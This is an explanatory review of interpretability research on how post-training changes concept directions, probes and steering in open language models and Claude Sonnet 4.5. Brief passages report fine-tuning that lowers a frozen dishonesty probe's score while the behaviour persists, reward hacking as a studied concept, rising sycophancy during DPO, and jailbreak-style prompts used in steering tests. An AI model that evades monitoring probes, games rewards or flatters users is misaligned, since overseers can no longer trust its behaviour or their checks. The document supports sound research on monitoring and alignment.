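# How alignment training changes the internal representations of different concepts

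## What is a concept inside a language model, and what kinds of training could change it?

A large language model is a neural network that takes the beginning of a passage and computes a probability for every possible next piece of text. Software builds an answer by choosing one piece after another. Developers turn the model into an assistant through several further rounds of training, some of which are meant to make its answers helpful, honest and harmless. Researchers in interpretability, the study of how neural networks work internally, have found patterns of numbers inside these models that represent concepts such as truth, refusal, honesty and sadness. Training can change an assistant's answers a great deal without changing those patterns, and the reverse can also happen, so good answers alone do not show what training did inside the model.

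Most of the evidence comes from open models, whose parameters (the numbers that training adjusts) anyone can download and inspect. These models have about 1 to 10 billion parameters, which is small by current standards. One detailed study covers a frontier model, Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.5.

### From text to activations

Software splits a text into tokens, which are words or parts of words, and the model turns each token into a list of numbers. These lists then pass through a stack of layers, several dozen in most models. An activation is the list that the model computes for one token at one layer. Llama-3.1-8B, an open model from Meta used throughout this literature, has 32 layers, and each activation holds 4,096 numbers.

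Each layer reads the running activation, computes something from it and adds the result back. This running total is called the residual stream, and most of the studies discussed below measure activations there. Information that an early layer adds can remain available to every later layer.

Tokens also exchange information through a mechanism called attention, in which the activation at a given token can draw on earlier tokens but not later ones. The answer comes from the activation at the last position, after the final layer. Laubrock (2026), in *Represented but misread*, infers from this that when a question follows a passage in the prompt, whatever the model has computed about the passage has to reach the answer through the tokens that come after it. A model can therefore represent a fact at one place in the prompt and still answer as if the fact were missing.

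### Concepts as directions

The numbers in an activation can be treated as coordinates, which makes each activation a point in a space of several thousand dimensions. According to the linear representation hypothesis, models encode many concepts as directions in this space. A familiar example comes from word embeddings, an older technique that gives each word one fixed list of numbers. As Lee, Canby and colleagues recount in *A Survey on the Linear Representation Hypothesis* (2026), researchers noticed in 2013 that the step from "king" to "queen" was about the same as the step from "man" to "woman". That shared step is a direction that represents gender.

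A single activation can have components along thousands of directions at once. *Mechanistic Indicators of Understanding in Large Language Models* (2025) gives the example of an activation that may point towards tallness, symmetry, pyramid, peak and perhaps the Matterhorn.

Researchers usually find a concept's direction by averaging the model's activations on examples of the concept and subtracting the average on examples of its opposite, a method called difference in means. Scherbakov, Chernikov and colleagues (2026) did this for 1,036 pairs of opposites in *From Stories to Features*, using about two million machine-written stories. They stress that the pair defines the direction. Contrasting honesty with deception would give a different direction from contrasting honesty with tactlessness, though both could be labelled "honesty".

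Researchers use such directions for probing and steering. A probe is a simple classifier trained to read a concept from a model's activations. Steering means adding a concept direction to the activations while the model writes, to see whether its behaviour changes. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B, an open model from Alibaba, a real user's request to argue for its own superiority over rival systems. The model called itself a genius when steered towards overclaiming, and offered to describe its capabilities and limitations when steered the opposite way, towards intellectual honesty about limits.

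The strong form of the hypothesis, that models represent every concept they use as a direction, is false, because some models arrange the days of the week in a circle. The weak form, that some concepts are directions, is almost impossible to refute, since any counterexample can count as one of the concepts that are not. Lee and colleagues conclude that a claim of this kind becomes definite only once it names the model, the place in the model, the concept and the data. The definition of the concept can matter a great deal. In a network trained to predict moves in the board game Othello, probes for black and white discs reached only 62 to 75% accuracy, whereas probes for "mine" and "yours" reached 99%. Depth matters as well, because probing and steering tend to work best in the middle layers. In comparisons before and after training, a careless change of layer or data can therefore be mistaken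 for a change in the model.

### The stages of training

Training starts with an enormous amount of text. An algorithm adjusts the model's parameters so that the model gives more probability to the token that actually comes next. The result is called a base model. Predicting human writing well probably requires some representation of human concepts. For example, Anthropic's researchers point out in their work on Claude that an angry customer writes a different letter from a satisfied one.

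A base model continues text and may not answer a question. The textbook *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025) uses the prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy. Post-training is everything developers do to turn a base model into a useful assistant.

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) usually comes first. Developers collect prompts with example answers and train the model to imitate the answers, using the same next-token prediction objective as in pretraining. They also wrap each turn in special tokens that mark who is speaking. Lambert says this stage mostly teaches the question-and-answer format and basic instruction-following.

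Preference training works on whole answers. In its classic form, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), people compare pairs of answers, and developers train a second network, the reward model, to predict which answer people prefer. The language model then writes its own answers, the reward model scores them, and the training algorithm makes high-scoring answers more likely. Direct preference optimization (DPO) skips the reward model and trains the language model directly on pairs of better and worse answers. Both methods use examples of what to avoid, which plain imitation lacks.

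Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) replaces human preference with an automatic check. In *How LLM Task-Adaptation Reshapes Alignment*, Elcock, Shen and colleagues (2026) used a typical setup in which a mathematical answer earned a reward of 1 if it was equivalent to the correct one and 0 otherwise, and a program earned the fraction of tests it passed.

Reinforcement learning can push a model too far. The reward is only a stand-in for what developers want, and a model can score well on it while its language deteriorates. Many recipes therefore include a KL penalty, named after the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which measures how far one probability distribution lies from another. The model in training, written π, then maximises

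$$\mathbb{E}\left[r(x,y)\right]-\beta\,D_{\mathrm{KL}}\left(\pi(\cdot\mid x)\,\|\,\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(\cdot\mid x)\right),\qquad D_{\mathrm{KL}}(P\,\|\,Q)=\sum_z P(z)\log\frac{P(z)}{Q(z)}$$

where x is a prompt, y is the model's answer, r is the reward, π_ref is a frozen earlier version of the model, and β sets the strength of the penalty. Suppose the earlier version would open its reply to some request with "Sure" or "Sorry" at even odds, and the new one prefers "Sorry" nine times in ten. The divergence for that choice is 0.9 log(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 log(0.1/0.5), or about 0.37. It would be zero if nothing had changed.

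The KL penalty is calculated only from output probabilities, so it protects internal representations indirectly, if at all. There is some evidence that it does, though it comes from a single model and the effect is modest. When Elcock and colleagues added a weak KL penalty (β = 0.05) to supervised fine-tuning on mathematics, the distance between a 3-billion-parameter model's average activations on harmful and harmless requests shrank to 87% of its earlier value. With stronger penalties, it shrank only to 92%. Some training recipes omit the penalty altogether. According to *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (2026), the reinforcement learning stage of Olmo 3, a fully open model from the Allen Institute for AI, does not use it.

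The training methods may also differ in how much they change a model because they learn from different text. SFT trains a model to imitate text from elsewhere, which may be far from anything it would have written. Reinforcement learning encourages or discourages the model's own answers, so each update tends to stay close to what the model already does. Lambert reports an experiment on following directions through city streets, in which researchers trained models with absolute directions such as "north" and then tested them with "left" and "right". Accuracy per navigation step rose from 80.8% to 91.8% after reinforcement learning and fell to 1.3% after SFT. The experiment measured behaviour, but its results make it plausible that SFT would also disturb internal representations more.

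### Alignment training and training for skills

Post-training is all the training that comes after the base model. Alignment training is the part meant to make a model helpful, honest and harmless, though in practice it isn't clearly separate from the rest. Preference training is mostly alignment training. RLVR on mathematics and code trains skills. SFT can do either, depending on the examples.

Tülu 3, a widely copied open recipe from 2024, mixes alignment training with skills training. Its SFT stage uses about a million examples to teach general instruction-following, mathematics and coding. Its preference stage uses about a million pairs to improve the same skills and make the model better at conversation. Only the last stage, RLVR on roughly 10,000 prompts, has a narrow purpose. A study that compares a base model with the finished assistant therefore cannot separate the effects of alignment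 training from those of skills training.

Studies differ in which models they compare, and therefore in what they can show. *How Post-Training Reshapes LLMs* (Du, Li and colleagues, 2025) compares base models with fully post-trained ones and with versions trained with SFT alone. Elcock and colleagues began with four finished assistants of 1.7 to 8 billion parameters and trained them further on mathematics or programming, so their results show how skills training affects existing alignment. The most informative designs follow one model through every stage. Olmo 3 makes this possible because its technical report, *Olmo 3* (2025), documents the SFT, preference and reinforcement learning stages separately, and researchers can use a checkpoint (a saved copy of the model) from the end of each.

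A study's findings can depend on which training stages it compares. *Sycophantic Agreement Transfers with Neutral Data via Contrastive Preference Optimization* (2026) reports that the rate at which the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 sycophantically agrees with users more than doubles during DPO, and that the increase persists through RLVR. A comparison that stopped after SFT would miss this increase.

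Frontier developers have moved on from this three-stage sequence. Lambert describes recipes from 2026 in which developers train several specialist models, sometimes more than ten, and then distil them into one. Reinforcement learning also uses a growing share of the computing power. Findings from SFT, DPO and a short RLVR run on a small model may carry over to such systems, but few studies have tested this.

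### Four meanings of "the representation changed"

Honest statements and dishonest statements each give a cloud of points in activation space, and we can draw an arrow from the centre of the dishonest cloud to the centre of the honest one. Training could change this picture in four ways.

Training may change the direction that represents a concept, so that the model still distinguishes the two cases but along a different line. Du and colleagues found that the direction for refusing requests differed between base and post-trained models, while the direction for the truth of statements stayed much the same.

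Training can also change the separation between the clouds, moving them closer together or farther apart without changing the arrow's direction. When the clouds overlap more, the model has less information to distinguish the cases. Elcock and colleagues found that the clouds moved closer together after SFT on mathematics and code, especially for refusal and power-seeking, while the clouds for stereotypes hardly moved.

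Training may also leave a concept's direction unchanged but make a given prompt activate the concept more or less strongly. The clearest case comes from Claude Sonnet 4.5, a frontier model. *Emotion Concepts and their Function in a Large Language Model* (Sofroniew, Kauvar and colleagues, 2026) extracted directions for 171 emotion words from it. In a summary of the same title, Anthropic reports that the model inherits these directions from pretraining, and that post-training changed how they activate, raising "broody" and "reflective" and lowering "enthusiastic".

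Finally, training may leave all of this the same but change how the rest of the model uses the concept, which is called a change of readout. Laubrock tested six open base models and their post-trained versions on true and false statements, some containing "not". Probes could read the truth of the statements almost perfectly in every model, but several base models answered badly, and post-training fixed their answers. A probe alone would have shown almost no change, because it detects whether information is present, not whether later layers use it.

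The four changes can occur together, and one can look like another. If a concept's direction turns, a probe fitted to the base model will give a weaker signal in the assistant, even when the concept is just as active. Much of the apparent disagreement between studies comes from using the word "representation" for different measurements.

Researchers disagree about how much change to expect from alignment training. The superficial alignment hypothesis, proposed in 2023, holds that a model acquires nearly all its knowledge in pretraining, and that alignment mainly teaches it which format and style to use. Lambert rejects this for modern post-training, though for light recipes he accepts a related view, that post-training draws out what the base model already contains. Laubrock's results fall between the two positions. The representation of the text stayed largely intact, but the changes reached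 well below the final layers and could make a judgment much better or much worse. We can't infer much about individual concepts from either position, and training could easily leave one concept alone and substantially change a closely related one. That leaves open which concepts change, by how much, and whether they are the ones that matter most for an assistant's honesty and safety.

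## How do researchers tell whether a concept's representation has changed?

To compare a base model with an assistant trained from it, researchers run the same texts through both and record the activations at the same layer and token positions. This works because post-training adjusts the base model's parameters rather than training a new model, so each coordinate of an activation keeps roughly its old meaning. Models from different families share no coordinates, so when Scherbakov and colleagues studied Qwen, Gemma and Llama models together, they could only compare how similar the concepts were to one another inside each model.

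No single measurement detects all four kinds of change (in direction, separation, activation and readout), so what researchers can find depends partly on which measurement they choose. The evidence on how well these measurements work comes from open models with at most 32 billion parameters.

### Finding a direction

Difference in means is the usual starting point. If h(x) is the activation for a text x at some layer, the concept direction is

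$$v=\mu_{+}-\mu_{-},\qquad \mu_{\pm}=\frac{1}{N_{\pm}}\sum_{x\in D_{\pm}}h(x)$$

where D₊ is a set of N₊ examples of the concept and D₋ a set of N₋ examples of its opposite. A text has many tokens, so researchers also have to decide which activations count as h(x). Du and colleagues use the last token of the prompt to find the direction for truth. Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, averages the last eight tokens, and Scherbakov and colleagues average a whole story after its first 50 tokens. Any of these will do, provided it is the same in both models.

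Many probes use logistic regression instead:

$$p(x)=\sigma\left(w\cdot h(x)+b\right)$$

Here σ maps any number to the range from 0 to 1, and fitting adjusts the weights w and the offset b until p is high for examples of the concept and low for their opposites. The weights also define a direction, but they are poorly suited to comparing models, because two probes can have different weights even when the underlying directions agree. In Tsatsos's data, cosines between base models and their successors were lower for probe weights (0.67 to 0.77) than for difference in means (0.82 to 0.86).

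Neither method guarantees that the direction represents the concept it is named after. In *Disentangling Steering Vectors*, Hiramatsu, Atarashi and colleagues (2026) cite an earlier experiment in which steering a model towards happiness could also make it comply with harmful requests. They argue that a difference-in-means vector tends to mix several concepts and styles. If training later changes the vector, any of these could be responsible.

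### Comparing the directions from two models

The cosine of the angle between the two directions is

$$\cos\theta=\frac{v_{\text{base}}\cdot v_{\text{later}}}{\|v_{\text{base}}\|\,\|v_{\text{later}}\|}$$

The cosine similarity between a concept's directions before and after training is 1 if they point the same way, 0 if they are at right angles and −1 if they are opposite. It measures only changes in direction, so it would stay at 1 if the activations for prompts with and without the concept moved together until they overlapped, or if the concept became more active on every prompt.

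It is hard to say what counts as a high cosine. In Qwen3-8B, Scherbakov and colleagues found a cosine of 0.943 between the direction for warmth versus coldness and the one for empathy versus indifference. The warmth direction's cosine with care versus harm was 0.850, and its median cosine with all the other concepts was 0.163. So even if a concept's directions in a base model and its assistant have a cosine of 0.94, the concept could have shifted by as much as the gap between two neighbouring concepts.

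A large turn in a concept's direction can also be part of a general change rather than one specific to that concept. Tsatsos compared four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters with two successors each: the developer's own chat model, and a "distilled" model that DeepSeek had trained by SFT on about 800,000 samples from its stronger reasoning model R1. The direction from harmless to harmful requests turned by 17 to 35 degrees. Tsatsos then built 38 control directions in the same way from labels unrelated to safety, such as whether a prompt began with "How" or was longer than the median. Under distillation, the control directions turned about as far as the harmfulness direction, and the prompt-length direction turned further in every model family. The turn in the harmfulness direction is therefore not enough to show that distillation changed the concept of harm in particular.

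A few coordinates of the residual stream have very large values, which can also distort a comparison by dominating the cosine. For the smallest of Tsatsos's distilled models, the raw cosine ranged from 0.63 to 0.99 depending on the prompts used. Dividing every coordinate by its standard deviation in the base model gave a steady 0.82. Results also depend on which vectors a study compares. *A Mechanistic Investigation of Supervised Fine Tuning* (2026) found cosines above 0.96 between whole activations before and after training, but as low as 0.557 between the same activations re-expressed by a sparse autoencoder, a network that splits activations into many narrow features.

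### Moving a probe from one model to the other

In a transfer test, researchers train a linear probe on the base model's activations and apply it, unchanged, to the later model's. They also train a new probe on the later model to measure how much of the information is still linearly readable. If the new probe does well and the old one does badly, the information is still present, but the old probe no longer fits how the model represents it. If both do badly, the later model may have lost the information or may hold it in a form that a linear probe can't read.

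Researchers usually score a probe by its AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, also called AUC. This is the probability that the probe rates a randomly chosen example of the concept higher than a randomly chosen example of the opposite. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ordering gives 1. AUROC depends only on how the probe orders the examples, so unlike accuracy, it doesn't require a cut-off between "yes" and "no".

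Tsatsos's probes for harmful requests worked almost as well after the representation rotated. On XSTest, a benchmark of harmful requests and harmless ones with similarly alarming words, their AUROC started at about 0.88 to 0.93 and changed by between −0.011 and +0.027 in the successor models. This is because a probe's score depends only on the part of an activation that lies along the probe's weights, so movement at right angles to the weights doesn't change the score.

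We can calculate how much a turn ought to cost. Suppose the scores for the two classes follow bell curves of equal spread, and let d′ be the distance between their means divided by that spread. Then

$$\text{AUROC}=\Phi\left(\frac{d'}{\sqrt2}\right),\qquad d'=\sqrt2\;\Phi^{-1}(\text{AUROC})$$

where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. If the direction turns by an angle θ, the classes are round clouds and nothing else changes, the old probe keeps a share cos θ of the separation. After a turn of 30 degrees it keeps 87%, which would lower an AUROC of 0.90 to 0.87. In the four distilled models the old probes kept 88 to 98% of the separation, though the angles predicted only 82 to 86%. That comparison rests on four numbers, and the chat models showed no consistent pattern. But the main result, little loss despite a clear turn, held in all four families and on a second set of prompts. A low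 cosine is therefore weak evidence that a model has stopped distinguishing two cases along the old line.

Probe transfer detects a rotation in a concept's direction only if the rotation affects the probe's performance. When scored by AUROC, transfer also misses any shift that moves both classes by the same amount. It doesn't show whether later layers use the information.

A failed transfer is harder to interpret. *Not All Drift Is a Mechanism* (2026) tested a probe on models adapted by learned additions to the prompt. The probe scored 0.77 to 0.83 on the original activations and 0.16 to 0.73 on the adapted ones. Padding the prompt to the same length harmed the transfer in a similar way, so the failure did not show that the adaptation had changed anything specific. Chat models raise the same difficulty, because their usual format surrounds a request with extra tokens. Tsatsos avoided it by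 giving every model the bare text, but this meant running the chat models outside their training format.

### Distance, spread and activation

The separation ratio compares the distance between the class means after training with the distance before:

$$R=\frac{\|v_{\text{later}}\|}{\|v_{\text{base}}\|}$$

A value below 1 means the centres of the two clouds have moved closer together. The ratio does not measure rotation or how widely the examples scatter around each centre.

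To find out whether a concept has become more or less active, researchers can read both models with one fixed probe, usually the base model's direction scaled to length 1:

$$a(x)=\frac{v_{\text{base}}}{\|v_{\text{base}}\|}\cdot h(x)$$

Researchers average a(x) over the same prompts in each model and compare the results. This is the natural test for a change in how active a concept is, provided the concept's direction is the same in each model.

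A small example shows how these measurements interact. Suppose an activation had only two coordinates. In the base model, examples of a concept average (3, 1) and examples of its opposite average (1, 1), so the concept direction is (2, 0), with length 2. After training the averages are (2.2, 1.9) and (1, 1). The new direction is (1.2, 0.9), with length √(1.44 + 0.81) = 1.5. The cosine and the ratio are

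$$\cos\theta=\frac{2\times1.2+0\times0.9}{2\times1.5}=0.8,\qquad R=\frac{1.5}{2}=0.75$$

The direction has turned by about 37 degrees, and the centres are a quarter closer together. The fixed base probe measures only the first coordinate. Its average on examples of the concept drops from 3 to 2.2, while its average on the opposites stays at 1. The gap between them therefore shrinks from 2 to 1.2, or 60% of its old size. This is the product of 0.8 (the cosine of the 37-degree turn) and 0.75 (the fraction of the distance that remains between the centres). Someone who looked only at this probe might mistake these two changes for the concept becoming less active.

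Whether the model has become worse at telling the cases apart depends on the spread within each class. Suppose each class had a standard deviation of 1 in every direction before training. The table shows the results if it stays at 1 and if it shrinks to 0.75.

| | Base model | Later model, same spread | Later model, smaller spread |
|---|---|---|---|
| Distance between class means | 2 | 1.5 | 1.5 |
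| Spread within each class | 1 | 1 | 0.75 |
| Distance divided by spread (d′) | 2 | 1.5 | 2 |
| AUROC of the model's own probe | 0.92 | 0.86 | 0.92 |
| AUROC of the base model's probe | 0.92 | 0.80 | 0.87 |

With the smaller spread, the classes are exactly as separable as before, although the separation ratio is 0.75. *Towards Robust Version Identification in the Wild* (2026) found a similar pattern in networks that recognise different recordings of the same song. Further training brought different songs closer together, but it brought recordings of the same song together even more, so the ratio of between-song to within-song distance rose from 2.78 to 3.23 on one of the test sets. Elcock and colleagues also measured shrinking distances after skills training, and researchers would need to check the spread within each class before concluding that information was lost.

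The example also shows why a fixed cut-off can exaggerate a change. The natural cut-off for the base probe is 2, halfway between the class means. It catches 84% of the concept's examples before training but only about 60% afterwards, even with the smaller spread. Moving the cut-off to the new halfway point, 1.6, brings this back to 79%. Tsatsos saw a similar problem on real prompts without changing the model. A cut-off that caught 90% of the harmful requests in XSTest caught only 19 to 34% of those in the OR-Bench benchmark.

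Fixed probes are most likely to mislead when a model is trained against them. *Alignment via Training Against Probes Without Losing Monitorability* (2026) describes fine-tuning that lowers a probe's score for dishonesty or harmfulness. If the probe stays frozen, its score can fall while the unwanted behaviour persists, so the paper also tests updating or retraining the probe after each change to the model. Ordinary post-training doesn't reward a model for evading a particular probe, but researchers still need to compare a falling score with the score from a newly trained probe.

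### How many examples does a direction need?

A direction computed from a few texts depends partly on the choice of texts, so two models with identical representations can appear to differ if their directions are computed from different texts. Scherbakov and colleagues measure this effect best because they use so many examples.

For each of 1,036 pairs of opposites, the researchers started with a short written description of the contrast. The description for "genuine goal pursuit" and "reward hacking" distinguished an agent that works towards the intended objective from one that finds ways to get credit without achieving it. A language model then invented a situation and wrote a story about it for each side, keeping the characters and constraints the same. Repeating this across five languages, ten genres and two story-writing models gave 1,000 stories per side, and the whole collection cost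 about $500. The researchers ran the stories through the base and instruction-tuned versions of Qwen3-8B, Gemma-2-9B and Llama-3.1-8B and, for every pair, took the difference between the two sides' mean activations.

Directions computed from only 8 stories per side classified new stories well, with a median AUROC of 0.81 to 0.93 depending on the model. But two directions for the same concept in the same model, each computed from a separate set of 8 stories per side, had a cosine similarity of only 0.39 to 0.47. With 128 stories, the median AUROC rose to between 0.985 and 0.997, and the cosine similarity rose to between 0.91 and 0.93. Directions computed from the two halves of the full set had a cosine similarity of 0.994 to 0.995.

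Simple arithmetic accounts for most of this. Treat each estimate as the true direction v plus a random error e, with the errors of the two samples independent of each other. The expected agreement is then roughly

$$\cos\approx\frac{\|v\|^2}{\|v\|^2+\|e\|^2}$$

and the squared length of the error falls in proportion to the number of stories. An agreement of 0.43 at 8 stories means that the squared error is about 1.3 times as large as the squared signal. With 16 times as many stories it should be about 0.08 times as large, giving a cosine of 0.92, as the researchers measured.

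A cosine of 0.43 corresponds to an angle of about 65 degrees. A study that drew 8 examples for the base model and 8 others for the assistant could thus report an enormous turn when nothing had changed. The remedy is to measure how well each model agrees with itself. If r_base and r_later are the cosines between directions from two separate samples within each model, a corrected estimate of the agreement between the models is

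$$\cos_{\text{corrected}}\approx\frac{\cos(v_{\text{base}},v_{\text{later}})}{\sqrt{r_{\text{base}}\;r_{\text{later}}}}$$

with the base direction taken from one sample and the later direction from another of the same size. If both models read the same examples, they also share part of the sampling error, which can make them look more alike than they are. Tsatsos applied a correction based on split samples, and it moved none of the cosines for the distilled models by more than 0.03, so sampling noise does not explain those turns. Du and colleagues used 128 harmful and 128 harmless prompts to find refusal directions. If prompts behave like stories, sampling alone could reduce the cosine to about 0.92 but not to the very low values they found between base and post-trained models.

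Some concepts need far more examples than others before their measured representations settle. Truthfulness versus lying, loyalty versus betrayal, and goal alignment versus goal misgeneralisation (pursuing the wrong goal in new situations) were among the slowest 5% of pairs to settle in all three model families. The two sides of such pairs use similar words, which was the best simple predictor of slow convergence. A survey that used the same modest number of examples for each of many concepts would therefore tend to show the largest apparent changes in the concepts closest to alignment.

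The format of a text can affect a concept's measured direction as much as the training does. Scherbakov and colleagues presented each story in five formats. They gave the base model a bare story and a story with a descriptive heading, and gave the instruction-tuned model three chat formats. In Qwen3-8B, directions from stories with the same descriptive information agreed at 0.964 between the two models. Within the instruction-tuned model, directions agreed at only 0.924 when the story moved from the user's turn to an assistant's reply with that information. Directions for verbosity, reasoning procedures and calibrated certainty were among the most sensitive to format, and those for comfort, violence and optimism were among the least. Comparing a base model on bare text with an instruction-tuned model in a chat format could therefore produce a convincing pattern of uneven change that comes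 from the format rather than the training.

### Scores near the ceiling

An AUROC of 0.99 is so close to the maximum of 1 that a large increase in separability barely raises it. Going from 0.99 to 0.999 takes an increase in d′ from 3.3 to 4.4, or about a third. If a study reports 0.99 both before and after training, separability may still have risen or fallen considerably.

The best remedy for AUROC's compression near 1 is to test probes on harder examples. When Tsatsos tested the probes on harmful requests against ordinary instructions, such as a request for three tips for staying healthy, AUROC was between 0.944 and 0.998. Against harmless requests that sound harmful, the base models' probes reached only 0.669 to 0.840, which leaves room to measure a change in either direction. If harder examples are not available, converting AUROC to d′ undoes the compression, but the estimates become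 unstable when a probe separates almost all the examples correctly.

Researchers also learn little about a classifier's direction from a high AUROC, because many lines can separate two clusters of points that lie far apart. The direction can change while the score stays the same, so researchers need to report both.

### Word cues and accidental correlations

In the English part of Scherbakov and colleagues' collection, "sorry" appears in 39 of the 200 stories about admitting an error and in none of the 200 about hiding one. A direction built from these stories might partly represent the word instead of the concept. Post-training is unlikely to change how a model represents "sorry", and the stories contain the same words when they are used to test the model before and after training. A direction that mostly represents vocabulary would therefore look well preserved even if the model's representation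 of the concept had changed.

To see how serious the problem was, the researchers built a classifier that used only the frequencies of words and two-word phrases. Its median AUROC was 0.986, nearly as high as that of the directions from inside the models. Removing 107 common function words, such as "the" and "to", lowered it only to 0.984. The classifier was worse at telling truthfulness from lying, with an AUROC of 0.834.

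Then, for ten concepts, they replaced the 30 most distinctive words on each side with neutral nouns such as "thing" or "place" and extracted the directions from Qwen3-8B again. Eight of the ten new directions had cosines of 0.94 to 0.98 with the originals. The lowest cosine, for a utilitarian answer to a moral dilemma, was 0.78. So a short list of distinctive words does not explain most of these directions, though less distinctive words could still contribute.

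Tsatsos compared probes with a classifier that used only the text of the prompts. XSTest is a demanding test for this comparison because it pairs similarly worded requests, such as "How can I kill a Python process?" and "How can I kill a person?" The probes scored 0.88 to 0.93 on XSTest, and the text classifier scored 0.73. On OR-Bench, the probes' advantage shrank to between 0.03 and 0.20, and the base models' probes flagged 29 to 42% of the harmless requests that sounded dangerous. These probes partly detected the appearance of harm, so a study that tracked them through training would also be tracking that appearance.

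Features other than vocabulary can also vary along with a concept. Karlekar, Shi and colleagues (2026), in *Do You CARE to Generalize?*, created such correlations deliberately. In one task, a direction had to distinguish singular from plural subjects. In 95% of the training examples, singular subjects appeared in simple phrases ("The grandfather") and plural ones in phrases with a relative clause. The difference-in-means direction was 93.3% accurate on new examples with the same correlation, 50.0% accurate without it, and 6.0% accurate when it was reversed, because the direction reflected the complexity of the phrase and almost nothing about number. In another task, the researchers correlated harmful requests with role-play and similar disguises. Accuracy in the 2-billion-parameter version of Gemma was 94.7%, 69.3% and 44.0% under the same three conditions.

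Their remedy is to label the context of each example and fit a direction in two parts:

$$w_z=w_0+w_z^{\perp}$$

The part w₀ is shared by all contexts, and the part w_z^⊥, orthogonal to w₀, is specific to context z. Together they can represent a concept that a model encodes somewhat differently in different contexts, which a single direction cannot do. With the correlation reversed, w₀ still identified harmful requests with 81.5% accuracy in Gemma, but its accuracy in Qwen2.5-7B was only 44.5% or 51.5%, depending on the layer. The method therefore helps but cannot replace balanced examples. Where possible, it is simpler to include both sides of the concept equally often in every context.

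### Who wrote the examples

Most recent studies use examples written by a language model, and the choice of model affects the concept's direction. Eldagla, Rane and colleagues (2026), in *Reward Basis Decomposition for Interpreting Preference Heterogeneity*, had two language models write contrasting examples for six concepts from the same instructions, then computed the directions inside a reward model built on Llama-3.1-8B. Directions from the two language models' examples had an average cosine similarity of 0.667. Sampling noise did not cause this difference, because directions from two halves of one language model's examples had a similarity of about 0.95.

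Agreement varied widely between concepts around this average. The cosine between the two directions was 0.953 for creativity and 0.758 for confidence, but −0.248 for repetition, an angle of about 104 degrees. Both sets of repetition examples had looked correct when the researchers read them. A change that seems to move a model "towards repetition" might therefore seem to move it away from repetition if a different writer had produced the examples.

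Scherbakov and colleagues found a milder effect. Directions from one writer's stories separated the other writer's stories almost perfectly, with AUROC between 0.993 and 0.998, but the two writers' directions agreed at only about 0.87. Agreement was about 0.95 when they compared one language with the rest and about 0.92 when they compared one genre with the rest, so the writer mattered more than either. Their examples covered many genres and languages and paired each story with a counterpart about the same situation, which may be why agreement was higher than in Eldagla and colleagues' study. The two studies also used different models and concepts, so the reason is uncertain.

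Eldagla and colleagues recommend naming the writer of the texts and keeping it fixed, or averaging directions over several writers. Comparisons of a model before and after training should use the same texts for both versions. If each version wrote its own examples, the assistant's more polished prose would affect its concept directions, and a difference in writing style would look like a difference in representation. Fixing the writer removes that error, but the amount of change could still depend on whose texts the study used. Researchers can check this by repeating the analysis with a second writer's texts.

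### Does the model use what the probe reads?

All five measurements describe activations, but none shows how the rest of the model uses them. A probe can find information that the model fails to use, as in some of Laubrock's base models. To detect a change in how the model uses its activations, researchers have to intervene in the model and observe its output.

Du and colleagues took the direction for truth from one model and added it to activations in another while the model judged statements as true or false. They scored the result by an intervention effect. For false statements it is

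$$\text{IE}=\frac{\tilde P-P}{1-P}$$

where P is the average probability of answering "TRUE" minus that of answering "FALSE", and P̃ is the same quantity after steering. A score of 0 means no effect, and 1 means that the model now calls the false statements true with complete confidence. If P rises from −0.6 to 0.68, the effect is 1.28/1.6, or 0.8. For refusal, the researchers also removed the direction from the activations at every layer:

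$$h\leftarrow h-\hat r\,(\hat r\cdot h)$$

Here r̂ is the refusal direction scaled to length 1. If a model stops refusing once it loses this component, the component helped produce the refusals.

To see what training changed, researchers steer the later model with the base model's direction. If this works as well as steering with the later model's own direction, the layers downstream of the push still respond to the old one. If the two directions have a high cosine similarity but the same push has a much larger or smaller effect than it had in the base model, the way those layers read the direction has probably changed. The pushes must be comparable in size, so Scherbakov and colleagues scale them to the typical length of an activation at the chosen layer.

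Steering experiments need their own controls, because any large enough change to a model's activations will affect its output. Scherbakov and colleagues gave Qwen3-8B prompts designed to make it answer harmful requests, and steered it away from directions associated with unsafe behaviour. The average harmfulness score fell from 0.527 to 0.079. Steering with random directions of the same strength also lowered the score, to 0.377, so about a third of the reduction was not specific to the unsafe-behaviour directions.

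Successful steering does not prove that a direction measures the concept it is named after. In Karlekar and colleagues' experiment on singular and plural subjects, one direction classified only 6% of the reversed examples correctly because it mostly tracked the complexity of the phrase. Steering with it could still push GPT-2, an early and small language model, towards the opposite verb form. A direction may pass either the classification test or the steering test and fail the other, so a claim that training changed how a model represents a concept needs evidence from both.

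## Which concepts are inherited from the base model, and which does later training rewrite?

Du and colleagues studied factual knowledge, truth, refusal and confidence in the same families of models. They found fairly strong evidence that the truth direction survives post-training. The change they found in the refusal direction is harder to interpret, because base models sometimes refuse too and the usual way of finding a refusal direction also picks up whether a request is harmful. Nearly all the evidence comes from open models with 0.5 to 12 billion parameters.

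Most of Du and colleagues' experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Mistral-7B. For each, they compared the base model, the developer's finished instruct model, and a version trained only with SFT on the open Tülu data. Other researchers made the SFT version of Llama from the same base model with different data, so it is not an earlier stage of the instruct model, and a difference between the two could come from the data as well as the training method.

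### Where models store facts

Causal tracing locates the activations that carry a fact by copying them from one run of the model into another. Du and colleagues used pairs of statements such as "The city of Paris is in France" and "The city of Seattle is in France", which differ only in their subject. The prompt gave four other statements with the label TRUE or FALSE, then the final statement, and the model had to supply its label. The researchers first ran the true statement and saved every activation. They then ran the false statement many times, each time replacing the activation at one layer and one token with the saved one. For each replacement they recorded

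$$M_i^l=\log\frac{P(\text{TRUE})}{P(\text{FALSE})}$$

where l is the layer and i the token position. If a single copied activation makes the model call the false statement true, that activation carries information about the fact.

Averaging the causal tracing results over many pairs gave a map of each model, with a value for every layer and token. The activations that mattered were at the subject, the object and the last token. The Llama base model's map correlated with those of its two successors at about 0.98 to 0.998 across seven sets of statements. Mistral's correlations ranged from 0.968 to 0.999, except on one set where the SFT version called most false statements true, so causal tracing had no effect to measure. Post-training might mainly alter the facts it covers, so one set contained facts from the Tülu training data. The Llama correlations on that set were still 0.997 and 0.998.

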